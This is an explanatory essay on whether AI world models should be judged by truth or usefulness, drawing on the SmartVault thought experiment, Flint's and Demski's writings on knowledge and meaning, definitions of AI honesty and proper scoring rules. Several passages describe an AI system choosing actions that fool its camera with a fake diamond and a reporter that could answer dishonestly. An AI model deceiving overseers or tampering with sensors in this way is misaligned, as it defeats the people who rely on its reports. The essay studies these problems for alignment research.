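# True or useful: what makes an AI system's world model correct

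## World models and the two standards for judging them

A world model is the part of an artificial intelligence (AI) system that represents the system's surroundings and how they will change. A robot about to push a cup across a table can use one to work out beforehand whether the cup will slide or tip over. The psychologist Kenneth Craik described the same idea in 1943, proposing that living things survive partly by carrying "working models" of the physical world in their minds, which let them try out an action before they risk it. Engineers now apply the term to video generators, to the simulators inside game-playing programs and to language models that plan their way through a website. In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, the Physical Intelligence Team of Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) finds no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict.

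Researchers also disagree about how to tell a good world model from a bad one. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, observes that a vision researcher may judge a world model by how lifelike its images are, while a researcher in reinforcement learning (training by reward) judges it by whether it improves performance on a task. A layman would instead first ask whether the model is true. Philosophers have long argued over the same choice of standard for scientific theories. A model is correct by the realist criterion if it matches the world, and by the instrumentalist criterion if it works, which can mean either that it forecasts future sensor readings or that it helps someone reach a goal.

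### A vault, a diamond and a camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault that protects a diamond. The building has a camera and many actuators, moving parts that can stop a thief. No person knows how to operate them all well, so an AI system does it. The system is built around a predictor, a model trained to forecast what the camera will show, given recent footage and a possible sequence of actions. People judge which forecasts look good, and another model learns to imitate their judgments. The system then searches for actions whose forecasts would be judged good.

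Many of those action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them may swap the diamond for a fake, or put a false picture in front of the camera. The forecast for such a sequence shows a diamond, and it is accurate because the camera will show one too.

The camera image is an *observable*, a quantity that the system's sensors report. No sensor in the vault reports whether the stone is a real diamond, but a model may still have a variable for it. A variable that the model uses to explain observables but never receives as data is a *latent variable*. In the case that Christiano and colleagues work through, the predictor is a Bayes net, a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to the variables that depend on it. The predictor takes the footage so far and the planned actions as fixed values and computes probabilities for everything else, including the footage to come.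 Its latent variables may be as coarse as whether the diamond is in the room or as fine as the voltage on one wire. If the predictor forecasts a picture of a diamond because a robber will tamper with the camera, some of its latent variables must represent the tampering.

A model's *ontology* is the set of objects, properties and variables it uses to describe the world, and two models of the same vault can have different ontologies. A person might have a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor might have no such variable and instead record what occupies each point of space. A short procedure can translate its description into the person's by searching the points for the diamond, then checking which of the person's values covers that point. If the predictor's ontology is less familiar, nobody may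 know of such a procedure.

Engineers usually describe all this mathematically as a *partially observable Markov decision process*. The surroundings are in a state x, which the system cannot inspect. When the system takes an action a, the surroundings pass to a new state with a probability that depends on x and a, and the sensors return an observation o with a probability that depends on the state. Chu and colleagues use a separate letter, z, for the latent state that the model has learned, to distinguish it from x, the actual state of the vault. The training set of footage and actions contains values of o and a but not x, so the learning algorithm can correct a bad forecast of the footage but cannot compare z with x.

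A *goal* is whatever the system, or the person who uses it, is trying to bring about. A *decision problem* represents a goal formally as a set of actions, with a payoff for each action in each state. Chu and colleagues place the payoffs and the rule for choosing actions outside the world model, as components that use it. The same predictor could serve an owner who wants to keep the diamond and a burglar who wants to take it.

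### Matching the world

On the realist criterion, a world model is correct to the extent that what it represents is true, whether or not anyone benefits from it. A model that represents a diamond on the pedestal is right about that if a diamond is there and wrong if not. The criterion includes "to the extent" because no model is complete. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* defines a world model as a compressed model of how the physical world passes from state to state, made with finite computing resources, which makes incompleteness part of the definition. But leaving something out is different from getting it wrong, so a model with no variable for the dust on the pedestal contains no error about the dust.

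The criterion comes from scientific realism. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, formulated realism as the view that science aims at "a literally true story of what the world is like" and that to accept a theory is to believe that it is true. *Meta-Stance Choice in the Scientific Realism Debate* (Pils 2025) emphasizes what one ought to believe. In its account, a realist believes in some of the unobservable entities or structures that science puts forward, and holds that scientific investigation supports this belief strongly enough to make it obligatory. In an AI system's world model, latent variables play the role that unobservable entities such as electrons play in a scientific theory.

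Some realists make a much stronger claim. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) describes a metaphysical realism on which the world has one structure, independent of any observer, and all sufficiently powerful models converge on it. The realist criterion does not need this, since the person's variable for the diamond's location and the predictor's grid of points can both be right about the diamond. It does need a question with a reasonably definite meaning, and Christiano and colleagues consider only questions of that kind. Swapping the diamond for a fake and running off with it is clearly robbery, but they set aside unclear cases, such as replacing its atoms one by one with new carbon atoms over many years.

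### Two things that go by the name of instrumentalism

Instrumentalists about science regard theories as tools. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025), which pairs opinions about physics with philosophical positions, classes as instrumentalist the opinion that physical theories reveal no hidden aspects of nature and serve to classify, manipulate and predict phenomena. However, a model may be good for predicting phenomena but poor for manipulating them, or the reverse.

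*Predictive adequacy* means getting the probabilities of all observables right, with nothing required of latent variables. *An Irreducible Quantum Advantage in Aligning World Models with Reality* (2026) has an exact version of it under the name of faithfulness. Write h for the history so far, a for the next action and y for the outcome that the system then observes. A world model is faithful when

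P(y | h, a) in the model = P(y | h, a) in the world, for every h and every a.

This equation contains no latent variables, so models with very different internals can all satisfy it. *AI in a vat* (2025), a study of how to build simulated worlds for testing AI agents, therefore advises designers to consider the whole class of world models that the agent could not tell apart, then choose one according to their priorities, such as saving computation.

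Predictive adequacy is related to constructive empiricism, a philosophical view that van Fraassen set out in *The Scientific Image* (1980). On this view, science aims at theories that are *empirically adequate*, meaning that what they claim about observable things and events is true, and accepting a theory requires believing only that it is empirically adequate. Van Fraassen does not deny that electrons exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he reads theories literally, so a claim about electrons is true or false like any other, whereas stricter instrumentalists reinterpret such claims. He denies that science has to aim at truths about unobservables but, as Pils adds, never denies that people can come to believe them.

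The two views are only partly alike, because they differ on what counts as observable. For van Fraassen, a thing is observable if people would observe it with their unaided senses were it present to them in the right circumstances. A diamond is observable, since someone could walk into the vault and look. Suppose the pedestal is empty but the camera shows a false picture of the diamond. A theory that says the diamond is still there fails van Fraassen's test, even if it predicts every camera image correctly. The same theory can still be predictively adequate, because predictive adequacy concerns only sensor readings. Predictive adequacy is more demanding in another respect, because the equation above also covers histories that never happen, while empirical adequacy concerns only observable phenomena that actually occur at some time.

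Instrumentalism can also mean *usefulness for goals*. Bosch and colleagues, who favour this as a working standard for cognitive neuroscience, trace it partly to the pragmatist tradition in philosophy, on which a good representation captures the differences that matter for the system's goals. A hunting tiger needs to know where its prey is and what it can do about it, but it doesn't need a particle-level simulation. The world models of a bat and a bee share structure only where their niches overlap, and on this view neither is more correct in any absolute sense. In engineering, Chu and colleagues similarly define the value of world models by the quality of the decisions the models enable. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* warns that a video generator can produce strikingly realistic futures and still be unreliable for control if it fails to preserve hidden state or the effects of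 interventions.

### One model, three verdicts

Suppose a thief replaced the diamond with a glass copy last night. The copy looks the same on camera, and nothing the vault's actuators can do to it would reveal the difference. A model of the vault has a latent variable for the object on the pedestal, set to "diamond". The model's probabilities for future images are right, whatever the system does.

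This model is wrong about the stone by the realist criterion, though it may be right about the doors and the lights. It fully meets the standard of predictive adequacy. Whether it is useful depends on the goal. A security firm that is paid as long as the footage shows a stone on the pedestal loses nothing through the error, but an owner who is about to sell the stone, or who could still catch the thief by calling the police tonight, may lose a great deal.

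The flawless score also depends on which sensors the vault has. Diamond conducts heat far better than glass, so a probe measuring conductivity would expose the model at once. Christiano and colleagues think adding sensors is sensible but insufficient, because a sophisticated enough plan might fool the new ones too.

A model can also be useful without being predictively adequate. Suppose a diamond is safe in a vault, and the model correctly represents it as lying on its pedestal. The chance that a thief comes tonight is 1%, but the model puts it at 30%, so its forecasts of what the camera will show at the door are badly off. Suppose also that locking the vault costs 1, a theft from an unlocked vault costs 1,000, and the lock stops every thief. Locking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a thief exceeds 0.1%. Both 1% and 30% exceed that, so an owner who relies on the model locks the vault,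 as she would if she knew the true probability. For this decision, the model is as good as a perfect one. If locking costs 50 instead, the threshold rises to 5%. The owner still locks the vault, but leaving it unlocked would have cost her only 10 on average, so the model's error costs her 40.

### Truthfulness, honesty and belief

When a system answers questions in words, its statements need judging as well as its model. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) calls a system truthful if what it states is true, and honest if it states only what it believes. We check truthfulness by comparing a statement with what is in the vault, and honesty by comparing it with the system's beliefs. In the glass copy example, suppose the system states that the diamond is on its pedestal. If it represents the stone as a diamond, the statement is honest but false. If its latent variables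 represent the swap and it believes accordingly, the statement is both false and dishonest. A system can even be dishonest while stating a truth, if it says the diamond is there, and it is, but the system believes it is gone. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, uses "accuracy" for the comparison between belief and fact, which is the realist criterion applied to a single belief.

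*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalizes the distinction with two causal diagrams, one for the true structure of the environment and one for the agent's beliefs about it. An answer to a question about some variable Y is honest exactly when it gives the value of Y that is most probable given the agent's beliefs. Even a badly informed agent can always be honest in this sense, though it cannot always be truthful.

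This definition of honesty assumes that the agent has beliefs with definite content, since there has to be a fact about which value of Y it finds most probable. Whether AI systems have such beliefs is open to dispute. *The MASK Benchmark* refers to mounting evidence that AI models hold beliefs in a meaningful sense. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is more guarded. It says that interpretability methods sometimes reveal what a system assesses to be true, but that honesty is "operationally undefined" where researchers cannot tell what, if anything, the system assesses to be true. Evans and colleagues prefer standards of truthfulness partly because these do not require settling what it means for an AI system to believe something. They also argue that rules of honesty give a system an incentive to come to believe falsehoods that are advantageous, a loophole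 they call strategic delusion.

The predictor with its grid of points illustrates the difficulty because it has no variable for the diamond's location. To say that it believes the diamond is gone, one needs a procedure for translating its variables into the person's. Christiano and colleagues do not formally define knowledge, and they concede that they cannot precisely specify such procedures in general or explain why one should expect them to exist. Their intuitive picture is that the predictor's variables and the person's each correspond to reality in some "real" way, and that a correct translation goes through this correspondence. An instrumentalist who wants to talk about honesty must instead derive the belief's content from forecasts or payoffs.

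This matters because people ask such systems for more than forecasts of footage. An owner who asks whether the diamond is there wants an answer about the diamond, even though engineers trained the predictor on camera images, and she may not yet have decided what she will do with the answer. Christiano and colleagues hope to get it for her by training a reporter, a component that answers human questions from the predictor's internal state. With the glass copy on the pedestal, the image forecasts are the same whether the reporter answers yes or no. If a model needs only right forecasts to be correct, nothing about the model makes one answer better than the other.

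## Philosophical arguments about what makes a model true

We can call the predictor right or wrong about the stone on the pedestal only if some relation connects the numbers in a computer to the stone in the vault. The traditional account of this relation is the correspondence theory of truth, on which a belief is true if it corresponds to the way things are. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, often compare beliefs to a map and the world to the territory, and say that a good map matches the territory. This comparison doesn't explain what it means for a belief to match the world.

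The logician Alfred Tarski proposed a schema for truth, usually illustrated by the example that "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. In *ELK Thought Dump* (2022), an essay that connects latent knowledge with older philosophical questions, Abram Demski finds the schema unhelpful because it names the correspondence between sentences and the world without explaining it. An English speaker can complete the schema for any English sentence, but nobody knows what to write after "if and only if" for a pattern of activity inside a predictor.

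Some critics also object that correspondence requires unnecessary metaphysical assumptions. Demski argues this in *The Map-Territory Distinction Creates Confusion*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He uses the example of a "radical interpreter", a being philosophers sometimes imagine that has all the information needed to work out what a language means but doesn't understand it yet. If meaning depends on correspondence, this being must see all the physical facts. Anyone who formalizes this idea has to decide what those facts are, such as positions of particles or values of a field, and the account of meaning then depends on that guess about physics.

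### Looking for the map in physics

Alex Flint looked for the relation that makes a model true in a sequence of posts, *The accumulation of knowledge* (2021). The opening post, *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, describes a sealed shipping container with animals, plants and computers inside. Someone points to a region of the container and claims that knowledge is accumulating there. Flint asks what physical facts would make that claim true.

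He asks because he would want to know if a robot vacuum cleaner were building a sophisticated model of human psychology, and he might then switch it off. The machine might lie if questioned, so he hopes to find the knowledge by inspecting its internals. A satisfactory definition would therefore mention only physical states, without assuming which parts of the container are agents or computers.

A sailor's chart can be inked on paper or stored in computer memory. The inked line has the shape of the coast, but the electric charges in the memory cells look nothing like it. So defining knowledge as *resemblance*, where a region gains knowledge as it comes to look more like its surroundings, works for the paper chart but fails for the stored one.

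*Mutual information* does better. It measures how much learning the state of one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y),

where H, the entropy, is the amount of uncertainty in bits. If the diamond is equally likely to be in the vault or gone, its presence is uncertain by one bit, and a lamp wired to a perfect detector shares that whole bit with it. The encoding makes no difference, so a chart in memory does as well as a chart on paper.

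But almost everything has mutual information with almost everything nearby. Light reflected from the Earth strikes a rock in orbit and leaves subatomic traces on its surface, so if knowledge is mutual information, the rock holds an enormous amount of knowledge about human affairs. One reader of Flint's post argued that the rock, considered as a quantum object, really does hold all that knowledge. Flint replied that he wants to define knowledge as something ready for use. A vacuum cleaner that stores videos of people worries him less than one that stores a model of their psychology, even if that model could be derived from the videos.

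The realist criterion has a worse problem. Suppose two lamps are both labelled "diamond present", but one lights exactly when the diamond is there and the other lights exactly when it is missing. Each lamp has one bit of mutual information with the diamond, yet the first is always right and the second is always wrong. Mutual information shows that someone who knew how to interpret the lamp could tell whether the diamond is there, but it doesn't show which interpretation is correct.

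*Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers*, a later post in the sequence, tries to exclude the rock by adding a requirement about how a system stores information. A *digital abstraction layer* is a way of grouping a system's detailed physical states so that the current group is enough to predict the next one. The electrons in a memory cell can be arranged in countless ways, but an engineer needs only two groups, "high" and "low", to predict what the computer will do next. Flint proposes that knowledge is mutual information between the groups in one region and the detailed state of the whole system. The rock would not qualify, because the stray traces on it form no such groups.

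A computer that only stores every camera image is a counterexample to this proposal. It has at least as much mutual information with its surroundings as a computer that turns the same images into a model and then deletes them, because computing on old data cannot add information about the outside world. Replacing recordings with a model would therefore always count as a loss of knowledge. Flint finds this strange because the model is what lets a machine act.

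A reader also noticed a mathematical fault. If the whole system includes the region, then the group G is a function of the detailed state S, and knowing S leaves no uncertainty about G. Hence

I(G; S) = H(G) − H(G | S) = H(G).

The proposed measure of knowledge reduces to the entropy of the computer's own states. Flint had hoped that the layers would explain how a machine can gain knowledge of itself, but conceded this point.

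Demski long favoured a different relation, in which the model's causal structure matches the world's. In a computer simulation of a hurricane, for example, changing the air pressure at one place has effects that parallel those in the real hurricane. This match doesn't depend on any particular encoding. However, it fails when a system reasons about its model instead of running it forward. A guard who finds the vault door open in the morning infers that a thief came in the night, so his reasoning goes from the open door to the thief, the reverse of the causal order. One could ignore the causal order of the system's circuits and compare what it thinks would follow from various changes with what would really follow, but this requires translating its thoughts, and translation is what the theory was meant to explain.

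### Knowledge as readiness to act

Unlike these definitions, Flint's last attempt, in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, makes use central. He imagines a computer that scans the sky for a satellite and has only enough power to send it one message. At first, the computer would perform about equally well wherever the satellite was. As observations come in, the computer commits to one position, and its expected performance becomes good if the satellite is there and poor if it is anywhere else. On this proposal, knowledge is how sensitive an agent's performance is to the state of its surroundings.

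Flint's test for this is to move an agent from one environment to another at some moment and compare its performance there with how it would have done had it been there from the start. A go-kart that uses a camera to plan its turns will do worse if someone swaps a right turn for a left one at the last moment, so by this test it had knowledge of the turn. A simpler kart that drives straight until it bumps into a wall, then corrects itself, does the same after the swap as it would have done if the turn had always been a left. Adding a hard drive that records all its sensor data doesn't change how it drives, so this test doesn't count the recordings as knowledge, which avoids the counterexample to the previous definition.

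In the counterexample, a sailing ship's crew draws an accurate chart of a coastline, but the ship sinks before any action depends on the chart. The test implies that no knowledge accumulated on board, even though a visitor could have watched the crew draw the chart.

As a repair, one reader proposed that the chart contains knowledge for a navigator if he could steer by the shape of the coast after looking only at the chart. The sunken chart passes this test because the test doesn't require anyone to use it. But the same reader noted that a helmsman on the other side of the world, with no wish to sail along that coast, could steer by the chart only if someone first changed his goals. Another reader suggested that we count the chart as knowledge because we expect charts to be legible to the people around them. This again brings in agents, which Flint wanted to do without.

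A commenter on the opening post doubted that knowledge independent of goals would have a neat definition. Flint partly agreed, but asked whether there is really no objective difference between an ordinary rock from space and an alien artefact inscribed with deep facts about the universe and designed so that any intelligent species could decode it.

These cases are evidence against reducing knowledge to a physical correspondence, but they weaken the realist criterion less than they seem to. Nobody doubts that the sunken chart was accurate. The crew had conventions about what an inked line means, and by those conventions the chart was right if the coast ran where the line did. Flint found no physical substitute for the conventions. This hardly matters for a chart, because its makers could have explained them, but it matters for a trained predictor, which has no maker who knows what its variables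 stand for.

### Pragmatism

William James, one of the founders of pragmatism, sometimes defined truth in terms of usefulness. Other pragmatists do not redefine truth but hold that a belief is justified if it is useful.

One argument for caring only about usefulness compares an agent that values only success with one that also values having true beliefs but is otherwise the same. Let U(b) be the success a set of beliefs b brings, and T(b) the value the second agent places on the truth of b. The first agent picks the beliefs that maximize U, and the second picks those that maximize U + T. Since the first agent already gets the highest possible U, the second can never get more. If a false belief would bring more success than the truth, the first agent adopts it, while the second may give up some success to avoid it.

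The argument is valid, but it compares agents that can search all possible beliefs for the most useful ones. *True Belief is not Instrumentally Valuable* (2010) recounts Stephen Stich's case of Harry, whose plane will leave at 7:45 and crash. If Harry believed that it left at 8:45, he would miss it and live. But he could choose this false belief for its usefulness only if he knew about the crash, and then he could stay at home and keep his true belief about the timetable. An agent without such foresight usually has no better way to find useful beliefs than to look for true ones.

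Harry's case also supports a more basic reply, that truth and usefulness are separate properties. Believing in the later departure would help him even though the belief is false, and a correct count of the hairs on his arm would be of no use to him. The argument about the two agents depends on such cases, because without them the agents would always make the same choices. At most, the argument shows which property to pursue. A pragmatist who accepts this can still ask why anyone should care about truth when it isn't useful, but in asking, they already treat truth as something other than usefulness.

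Pragmatists have a better argument, which is that it is hard to say what pursuing truth alone would involve. Anyone building a model has to choose starting probabilities, decide which questions to answer and, if every available model is wrong somewhere, weigh their errors. Suppose one model of the vault mistakes the glass copy for a diamond but describes the locks correctly, and another identifies the glass but gets the locks wrong. A jeweller and a locksmith may disagree about which model is closer to the truth, and no further fact about the vault would settle their dispute.

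A realist can concede that ranking whole models can depend on goals. If one model is right about everything another is right about, and about something more, with no additional errors, it is more correct whatever anyone wants. When each model is right where the other is wrong, an overall ranking needs weights, and those may well come from goals. But the weights don't affect whether a particular stone is glass. The realist criterion therefore determines whether a model is right about each thing it represents, but only sometimes which model is more correct overall.

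Truth and usefulness also tend to go together, and the standard explanation doesn't require them to be the same thing. If your belief that doing A will achieve E is true, and you do A, you will achieve E. Other true beliefs help because you can infer beliefs of this kind from them. *True Belief is not Instrumentally Valuable* finds gaps in this reasoning. You may correctly believe that aspirin will relieve your headache, but swallow a sugar pill that a prankster put in the bottle. The paper also argues that truth accompanies success without causing it. If the sturdy hammers in a shop all happen to be blue, then blue hammers drive nails better, though their colour doesn't help. On that view, a model's success could still be evidence that the model is true, as a hammer's colour is evidence that it is sturdy.

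Epistemic instrumentalists apply instrumentalism to reasons for belief instead of truth, and hold that these reasons come from the believer's goals. The usual objection is that this leaves people with too few reasons. Suppose a passer-by with no interest in the vault sees a man run out with the diamond. The passer-by has excellent reason to believe that the diamond is gone, although the belief serves none of their goals. An instrumentalist can answer that almost any fact may turn out to be useful, so people do well to follow the evidence in general. Even if that answer works, the evidence they follow is about where the diamond is.

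A reader of Demski's essay proposed defining knowledge in terms of goals. A system contains knowledge if the agent who built it can use it to work out which actions will achieve the agent's goals in the environments the agent is likely to meet. By this definition, a USB stick of weapons blueprints in an otherwise lifeless universe contains no knowledge. Alice knows something about cars if she can drive one to the store for food, and she knows more if she can do so in a broken car. To compare her knowledge with Bob's, one would give her Bob's preferences, place her in many environments and see how well she does by his standards.

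Demski replied that this relies on a "magic goal/belief division". Replacing Alice's preferences with Bob's while leaving her knowledge intact requires knowing which parts of Alice are preferences and which are knowledge. The reader conceded the point and added that it would have been obvious if the example had been a bird and a dog.

Behaviour alone may not reveal the division. Suppose again that a lock costs 1 to use and stops every thief, and that an owner leaves her vault unlocked. She may think that a theft would cost her 1,000 and that the chance of one is below 0.1%, or that a theft would cost her only 50 and the chance is 1%. In either case she expects to lose less than 1 by leaving the vault unlocked, so different beliefs lead her to the same action.

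Another reader suggested scoring Alice over a range of goals, so that she could count as knowing about things she doesn't care about. This makes her score depend less on any single goal, but testing her on a new goal still requires separating her goals from her beliefs.

### The world from one set of sensors

The other form of instrumentalism judges a model by its forecasts and doesn't require goals. Demski's examples are Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of learning that considers every computable hypothesis, and AIXI, a theoretical agent built on it. In both, knowledge is the ability to predict observations, and the hypotheses are black boxes. Similarly, all we know about the predictor in the SmartVault is that it predicts its observations well.

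Demski thinks correct prediction, the obvious definition of truth for such a learner, is inadequate as a theory of truth, though he does not object to using it to choose hypotheses. He calls it a *first-person perspective*, and a solipsistic one, because it covers only claims about the learner's own observations. For a learner with one camera, "there is a diamond on the pedestal" could mean only something like "the camera will keep showing images of this kind", which would be true even if the object were a glass copy.

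The problem is clearer with two learners, one observing the vault through a camera and the other through a heat probe. If each learner's truths concern only its own readings, the two have no common subject, so they cannot disagree about whether the stone is glass.

A defender of prediction could require a model to predict the readings of every sensor that anyone might install, which few false models of the vault could do. But this requirement is much stronger than predictive adequacy, and the training data contain no readings from sensors that were not installed. Describing a single thing that all these sensors would respond to also requires a language that is not specific to any of them.

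Demski calls such a language a *third-person perspective*. "Left" is first-person language because it means different things to people facing opposite ways, whereas "west" means the same to both. He argues that people developed third-person language because they need to communicate, and that objective language is language that translates easily into many perspectives.

He then considers how an ordinary agent, Alice, might judge whether another agent, Bob, has true beliefs. She cannot compare his beliefs with reality directly, so she compares them with her own. If both translate their beliefs into a shared third-person language, correspondence reduces to equality, and Alice judges Bob's belief true if it is the same as hers. This account does not need an all-knowing interpreter, but it does not explain what makes a translation good.

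One reader objected that Demski's account covers only agreement between Alice and Bob, who may both be wrong. Demski allows for this. He says that Alice misjudges Bob when her own beliefs are mistaken, and he leaves open the question of objective truth, independent of any agent. Agreement cannot explain what makes Alice's belief mistaken. If she and Bob have both looked at the camera image, they will agree that the glass copy is a diamond.

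Agreement between observers is much better as evidence of truth than as a definition of it. If Alice uses a camera and Bob uses a heat probe, a glass copy of a diamond will make them disagree, and a fake that fooled both would have to imitate a diamond in two unrelated ways. Agreement therefore becomes stronger evidence as the observers' methods become more varied. This is easier to explain if a stone affects all the instruments than if truth consists in the agreement itself.

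In a discussion under the essay, Demski describes a pragmatist view that knowledge is roughly what the scientific community eventually agrees on. Under this view, Alice and Bob could be wrong today. Applied to eliciting latent knowledge, however, it would rule out on principle any case where the predictor's knowledge goes beyond human science, and those are cases where people would most want to question the predictor.

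One reader instead suggested infra-Bayesian physicalism, a mathematical theory in which the objective facts are about which computations are running and what values they take. Under this theory, claims would be about something objective without referring to any observer's sensors. The reader added that someone would still have to translate between the formal language of computations and one people understand.

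### Meaning from purpose

A chart has a key because people draw charts for a purpose. In *Teleosemantics!* (2023), Demski adopts a more general theory, teleosemantics, under which a symbol means whatever an optimization process has shaped it to reflect accurately. The process may be natural selection, as in the versions philosophers have developed, or a speaker's choice of words.

Demski thinks that comparing beliefs to maps, taken alone, leads to a regress. Maps get their meaning from the people who draw and read them, but those people can give maps meaning only through their own beliefs, which the comparison treats as more maps. Optimization ends the regress because a process can shape a symbol to fit something without first understanding the symbol.

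It also explains why a chart is about the coast and not the reverse. Mutual information can't account for this because it is symmetric. The difference is that when the two disagree, cartographers change the chart to match the coast.

The teleosemantic account also makes false belief easier to explain. Demski imagines a blindfolded person who believes she is in London when she is in Paris, and whose detailed mental map of her surroundings is entirely wrong. If beliefs meant whatever they fit best, hers might mean nothing, since they fit nothing around her. A supporter of the best-fit theory could reply that her years of more accurate beliefs help determine what these beliefs mean. Demski doubts that this must always be so, and dislikes making the meaning of one part of a map depend on all the others. On the teleosemantic account, her beliefs are about the streets around her because their function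 is to reflect those streets, and they are false because the streets are in Paris.

The theory thus uses both criteria. Purpose determines what a symbol is about, and the world then determines whether the symbol is right. The sunken chart was correct whether or not anyone ever used it, because the crew drew it to reflect the coast and it did so accurately. The theory also distinguishes the two lamps with identical labels, provided that the electrician meant each to light when the diamond is there. A realist can accept this, because once purpose has fixed the content, nobody's goals affect whether the diamond is present. An instrumentalist can add that without any purpose, the lamp could not have been right or wrong.

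Applying the theory to the predictor requires knowing what its training selected for, and training keeps the settings that forecast footage well. One could therefore argue that a latent variable represents a stone that looks like a diamond on camera, in which case the variable is right about the glass copy. One could also argue that it represents a diamond, because the training vaults contained real diamonds and their presence explains why the forecasts succeeded. The training footage fits both readings equally well. Without some further principle for choosing between them, a teleosemanticist cannot say whether the model is correct in the glass copy case.

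### Errors that never vary

If success determines what a representation means, it may be hard to explain how a representation can be wrong and still lead to success. Mendelovici (2016), in *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, raises this objection against a version of teleosemantics close to the philosopher Ruth Millikan's. In that version, a representation means the condition that normally had to hold for its users to succeed in doing what natural selection favoured.

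Beavers, for instance, slap their tails on the water when there is danger, and other beavers take cover. The behaviour helped their ancestors survive because there was often danger when and where they splashed, so a splash means there is danger here and now. If a beaver splashes when there is no danger, the splash is false. The theory handles occasional errors like this well.

Mendelovici is concerned with *reliable misrepresentation*, which is getting things wrong in the same way every time. An organism's representation R of a property P reliably misrepresents if every use of R to attribute P to something is false, and these uses reliably occur in the same kind of circumstances. In her main example, nothing is really coloured. People would still see ripe tomatoes as red and clear skies as blue, always falsely and always in the same situations. These experiences would be useful because they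 would help people tell things apart, and they would stay the same over generations.

She argues that teleosemantics cannot allow for reliable misrepresentation that is both stable and useful. Suppose a representation R once meant P because it occurred when P was present and this helped our ancestors survive. The environment then changes, P disappears, and R occurs whenever some other property Q is present. For a while, R reliably misrepresents. But if responding to Q is useful, selection will begin to preserve R for that reason, and in later generations R will mean Q. The error disappears because R's meaning has changed, without any change in what people experience or do.

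The philosopher Marc Artiga, whom Mendelovici is answering, accepts that teleosemantics excludes such cases but denies that this is a fault. In the colour example, a defender of teleosemantics could say that visual experience accurately represents how surfaces reflect light. Whether that is satisfactory depends on whether one thinks people could have been wrong about colour all along.

The same exclusion would be awkward in the vault case. Suppose that every vault in a training set contained glass, but the people who labelled the footage believed it was diamond. Training would shape a variable to respond to glass and would reward those responses. If meaning follows from what training rewarded, the variable means "glass" or "what the labellers take for a diamond", and it is never wrong. The owner would regard it as wrong every time, because her meaning of "diamond" did not come from this training.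 A teleosemanticist can explain her verdict by appealing to the purposes of a wider community that uses the word for a certain form of carbon. But then success in training does not establish what the variable means for her, and someone has to show that it matches her concept.

### What a lie means

Demski acknowledges that lying presents a further difficulty. On the simplest teleosemantic account, a sentence is about whatever its words were chosen to reflect. An honest speaker chooses words to reflect the facts, but a liar chooses them for their effect on the listener. If a thief tells the owner that her diamond is safe, he has not chosen his words to reflect where the diamond is. The account therefore implies that his sentence is not about the diamond, so it cannot be false, and it is hard to see how it could be a lie.

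Demski solves this by giving up on a single account of what an utterance means. A speaker lies, roughly, if he tries to give his audience a belief that differs from his own. The literal meanings of his words, however, come from the community that speaks the language. Its members use language to build a shared map of the world, and they maintain that map by exposing lies and even by pedantically correcting one another's word choices. The thief's sentence is about the diamond because English speakers use "diamond" to talk about diamonds, whatever he is using it for. Demski admits that this collective literal meaning is always somewhat vague.

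Demski also notes a worry that agents who choose their words, like all their other actions, for their consequences never optimize for accuracy, so nothing they say has meaning in the teleosemantic sense. He doesn't accept this conclusion. He thinks such agents can cooperate and can adopt accuracy as a robust subgoal in particular circumstances, though he would like a more detailed account of how this works.

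Even a truthful speaker may aim for more than accuracy. People often adjust a set of statements together to form a simple, coherent story. Demski suspects that this departs from an ideal form of honesty, in which a speaker chooses each statement separately for its accuracy. The same concern would apply to an AI system trained to give consistent answers. Its answers could agree because they all describe the vault accurately, or because training rewarded consistency.

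Demski's definition of lying, like the formal definition of honesty, works only for a speaker whose beliefs have definite content. The thief's neighbours can work out what he believes about the diamond from where he hides it and whom he avoids because they share most of his concepts, but they cannot assume that a predictor shares those concepts.

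## Theorems on forecasts: one goal, all goals, no goal

A jeweller and a locksmith may disagree about which flawed model of a vault is closer to the truth, because they need different things from the model. Statisticians and economists have studied such disagreements in a simpler setting, where a forecaster gives the probability of an event and everyone later learns whether it happened. In that setting, they can prove which comparisons between forecasters depend on the user's goal.

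Suppose a dealer buys stones without examining them. A real diamond is worth 1 to her and a glass copy is worth nothing. The seller asks a price t between 0 and 1, and a forecaster tells her the probability p that the stone is real. If she trusts the forecast, she buys whenever p is greater than t. She gains x − t if she buys and 0 if she doesn't, where x is 1 for a real stone and 0 for glass.

### From goals to scores and back

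A *scoring rule* gives a forecaster a mark that depends on the forecast p and the outcome x. The rule is *proper* if forecasters get the best expected mark by reporting the true probability. The best-known proper rule is the Brier score, a penalty of (x − p)². A forecaster who gives a stone a 0.7 probability of being real gets a penalty of 0.09 if it is real and 0.49 if it is glass.

Every decision problem produces a proper scoring rule. Let u(a, x) be the payoff of action a when the outcome is x, and let a*(p) be the action with the highest expected payoff if the event has probability p. Now give the forecaster the payoff of a user who trusts the forecast:

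S(p, x) = u(a*(p), x).

This rule is proper because a user who knows the true probability picks the action with the highest expected payoff. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, also prove the reverse. Given any proper scoring rule, they construct a decision problem in which the actions are the possible reports and the payoff is the score the report receives. The best action is then to report the true probability, and scoring forecasts by payoff gives back the original rule. Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, use this correspondence to write every decision problem as a proper scoring rule.

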